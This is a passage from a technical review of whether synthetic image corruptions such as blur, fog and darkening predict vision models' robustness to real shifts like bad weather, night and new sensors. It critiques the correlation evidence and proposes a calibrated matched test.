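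Each corruption has a list of 40 overlap scores, and a clustering program grouped corruptions with similar lists into six categories. Laugros and colleagues interpret five of them as spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. They checked the grouping on 21 other models and found that the drops in accuracy from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories. Adding a fourth type of noise to a benchmark therefore provides much less new information than adding a colour distortion.

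They then generated 1,000 random benchmarks of each of several kinds, with the same number of corruptions from every category they included. For each benchmark they compared the models' average drops with their drops on five real shifts: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. These are the average correlations:

| Benchmark | Corruptions | Categories included | Correlation with real shifts |
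|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| Random choice | 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| Random choice | 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| Random choice | 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| Random choice | 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| Random choice | 18 | 6 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | not applicable | 0.702 |

Including more categories raised the correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Balance between categories also mattered, since the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks so that some categories dominated.

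The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest, from 0.702 to 0.748. With 21 models, a single correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, although using the same models for both benchmarks cancels some of that error. The correlation with ImageNet-R rose from 0.565 to 0.707, but the one with ImageNetV2 fell from 0.857 to 0.785. ImageNet-P, an older benchmark of slight changes across a sequence of images, had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.920. Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for this exception.

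The figure of 0.857 for ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for nearly the same comparison, but the two groups used different models and measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which is often smaller for better models under both kinds of shift. They say that the drops are comparable only if the models have similar clean accuracy, and that their models do. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a collection that ranges from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt pretrained on extra data. Their selection method may well be sound, but repeating the experiments with effective robustness instead of the accuracy drop would show how much of the method's predictive power comes from the models' general ability.

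### Street scenes in real bad weather

Street scenes allow a closer comparison, because corruptions such as fog and snow have real counterparts. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The models were all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The synthetic test applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes at severity level 3. The real test used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar places at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions.

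The paper doesn't state how many models the correlations include, but it lists 26 combinations of network parts for Cityscapes, some of which it tested at two image sizes. If the number is 26 and the models are independent, the correlations have these approximate 95% ranges:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
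| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Many of the models are different sizes of the same design, so the true ranges are probably wider.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real shifts, and that researchers don't need to photograph the real ones. The results for individual corruptions make that hard to accept. Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. If the correlations reflected how closely each corruption imitates its real counterpart, synthetic fog should have been the better predictor. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost resembles fog to a network because both cover the image with a semi-transparent layer. Frost may also be better at separating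 strong models from weak ones.

Performance under ImageNet-C's brightness corruption may correlate weakly with performance at night because the corruption only makes pictures brighter. The comparison therefore tests whether models that perform well on overexposed streets also perform well on dark ones. A transformation that darkens pictures and adds noise might predict night performance much better.

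The correlations use raw scores and don't control for performance on clean Cityscapes images. The models range from U-Net, a 2015 design, to networks from 2023, and newer designs tend to be better at everything. A mixture of old and new designs could therefore produce a high correlation between synthetic and real scores even if the corruptions had little in common with weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which repeats the comparison as part of a larger benchmark, supports this concern. On a different dataset, it found some correlation between clean performance and performance under the worst corruption. It also found that transformer-based networks were slightly better on clean images there and much better on corrupted ones.

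Agnihotri and colleagues could check this with their existing scores by fitting a line to clean and ACDC performance and correlating the residuals. Their result may not hold at other severity levels, because they tested only level 3 and Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings can change with severity.

### Rankings that reverse in driving video

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE-Bench*, compared synthetic and real rain, snow, night and fog for models that answer multiple-choice questions about driving videos. They tested 23 models on both. Two of the larger ones swapped places in every condition:

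| Condition | Gemma 4-31B, synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2-32B, synthetic | Gemma 4-31B, real | Cosmos-Reason2-32B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Snow | 68.8% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Night | 74.7% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 73.1% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 87.3% |

Someone choosing between these two models by their synthetic results would pick the one that does worse in real weather. But the weather may not be the cause of this reversal. The synthetic set starts from footage of road accidents, while the real set comes from other driving collections and has different questions. Cosmos-Reason2 might have the same advantage on ordinary driving footage in sunshine. He et al. attribute the reversal to a broader shift.

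The reversals can also occur alongside a high overall correlation. Across all 23 models, the published accuracies on synthetic and real driving videos have a correlation of 0.86. However, accuracy on the clean versions of the benchmark's videos, most of which show daily life, has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in real weather. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between synthetic and real accuracy is about zero, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The added rain and fog therefore seem to have provided little information for ranking these models beyond what the clean videos already gave.

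Training on the synthetic videos raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%, though some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of question. The effect depended heavily on how He and colleagues trained the model. Two versions, each trained for two passes through the data but with different learning rates, differed on real weather in a way that their synthetic scores did not predict. They scored 87.4% and 87.3% on held-out synthetic questions, but on real weather the first scored 75.0%, which is worse than the untrained model, and the second scored 81.8%.

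In a smaller example from image classification, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained in three ways and finds that they rank differently on ImageNet-C than under real shifts. The evidence is thin because two of the three kinds of training have only one network each. The paper also shows how easily general improvement can look like robustness, since one network's ImageNet-C score rose from 64.5% to 70.7% just because it finished its training.

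*Beyond Accuracy* compares the ranking of 16 networks on clean satellite images with their ranking under synthetic shifts. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of networks keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch order as keep it. Under level 3 cloud, τ was 0.39, so about 70% of pairs kept their order. Under sensor noise, τ was 0.05 at level 3 and −0.13 at level 5.

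The synthetic rankings therefore reflect something that clean accuracy does not, as they must to be better predictors. But this difference may be of little use, because average accuracy under noise was only 15% at level 3 and close to guessing at level 5, so small differences could easily reorder the networks. The study doesn't compare the rankings with results under real cloud or real sensor faults, so it can't show whether they would help anyone choose a network.

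### From similar rankings to equal drops

Calibration needs more than a correct ranking of models. Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real drops would not justify using a calibrated drop to forecast the real one, because correlation ignores constant differences and changes of scale. Suppose five models lose 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 points on darkened photographs and 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 points, respectively, at real dusk. The correlation between the two sets of drops is exactly 1, but the model that loses 10 points on darkened photographs loses 15 at real dusk.

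The correlations above don't show whether the synthetic and real drops are equal. GRAPE-Bench can't test this because its real videos have no clean counterparts from which to measure a drop. Most models score higher on its real bad-weather videos than on its synthetic ones, presumably because the real videos have easier questions or scenes.

A matched test would start with labelled photographs of similar scenes at noon and at dusk, with the same classes, image size and file format. The researcher would measure how much accuracy the reference model loses at dusk, then darken the noon photographs until it loses the same amount. Since the reference model's losses match by design, the researcher would then check whether other models lose as much accuracy on the darkened photographs as they do at dusk.

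A comparison with an implausible transformation would make the result easier to interpret. In this invented example, the reference model loses 15 points at dusk, and the researcher calibrates both darkening and an opaque block to the same loss:

| Model | Real dusk | Darkening | Opaque block |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| C | 18 points | 16 points | 14 points |
| D | 8 points | 10 points | 15 points |
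| E | 21 points | 19 points | 17 points |

Predictions from darkening miss the real drops by 1.75 points on average, and predictions from the block miss by 5. Assuming that every model loses 15 points, like the reference, would also miss by 5, so the block does no better than that assumption. If darkening had done no better than the block, its resemblance to dusk would have been irrelevant to the prediction. The comparison should also include a prediction from each model's clean accuracy, since that takes the least work.

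The way researchers collect real photographs can also make the test misleading. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Selecting photographs that one model misclassified exaggerates the shift for similar models, so people, rather than a model, should select the photographs and remove unreadable ones.

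The real set also has to be large enough to estimate the drop in accuracy precisely. The noon and dusk pictures are different photographs, so the researcher can't reduce the error by pairing them. With 5,000 noon photographs at 90% accuracy and 1,000 dusk photographs at 75%, the standard error of the drop is about 1.4 points. With only 100 dusk photographs, it is about 4.4 points, which is too large to tell most of the rows in the invented table apart.

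*Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that pairs satellite datasets from different regions, sensors, sources and periods to compare performance before and after a real shift. A researcher could alter the images from one sensor until a reference model loses as much accuracy as it does on a second sensor, then check whether other models' losses on the altered images also match their losses on the second sensor. Noise and blur alone would probably not be enough, because a new sensor can also change the resolution and the wavelengths recorded.
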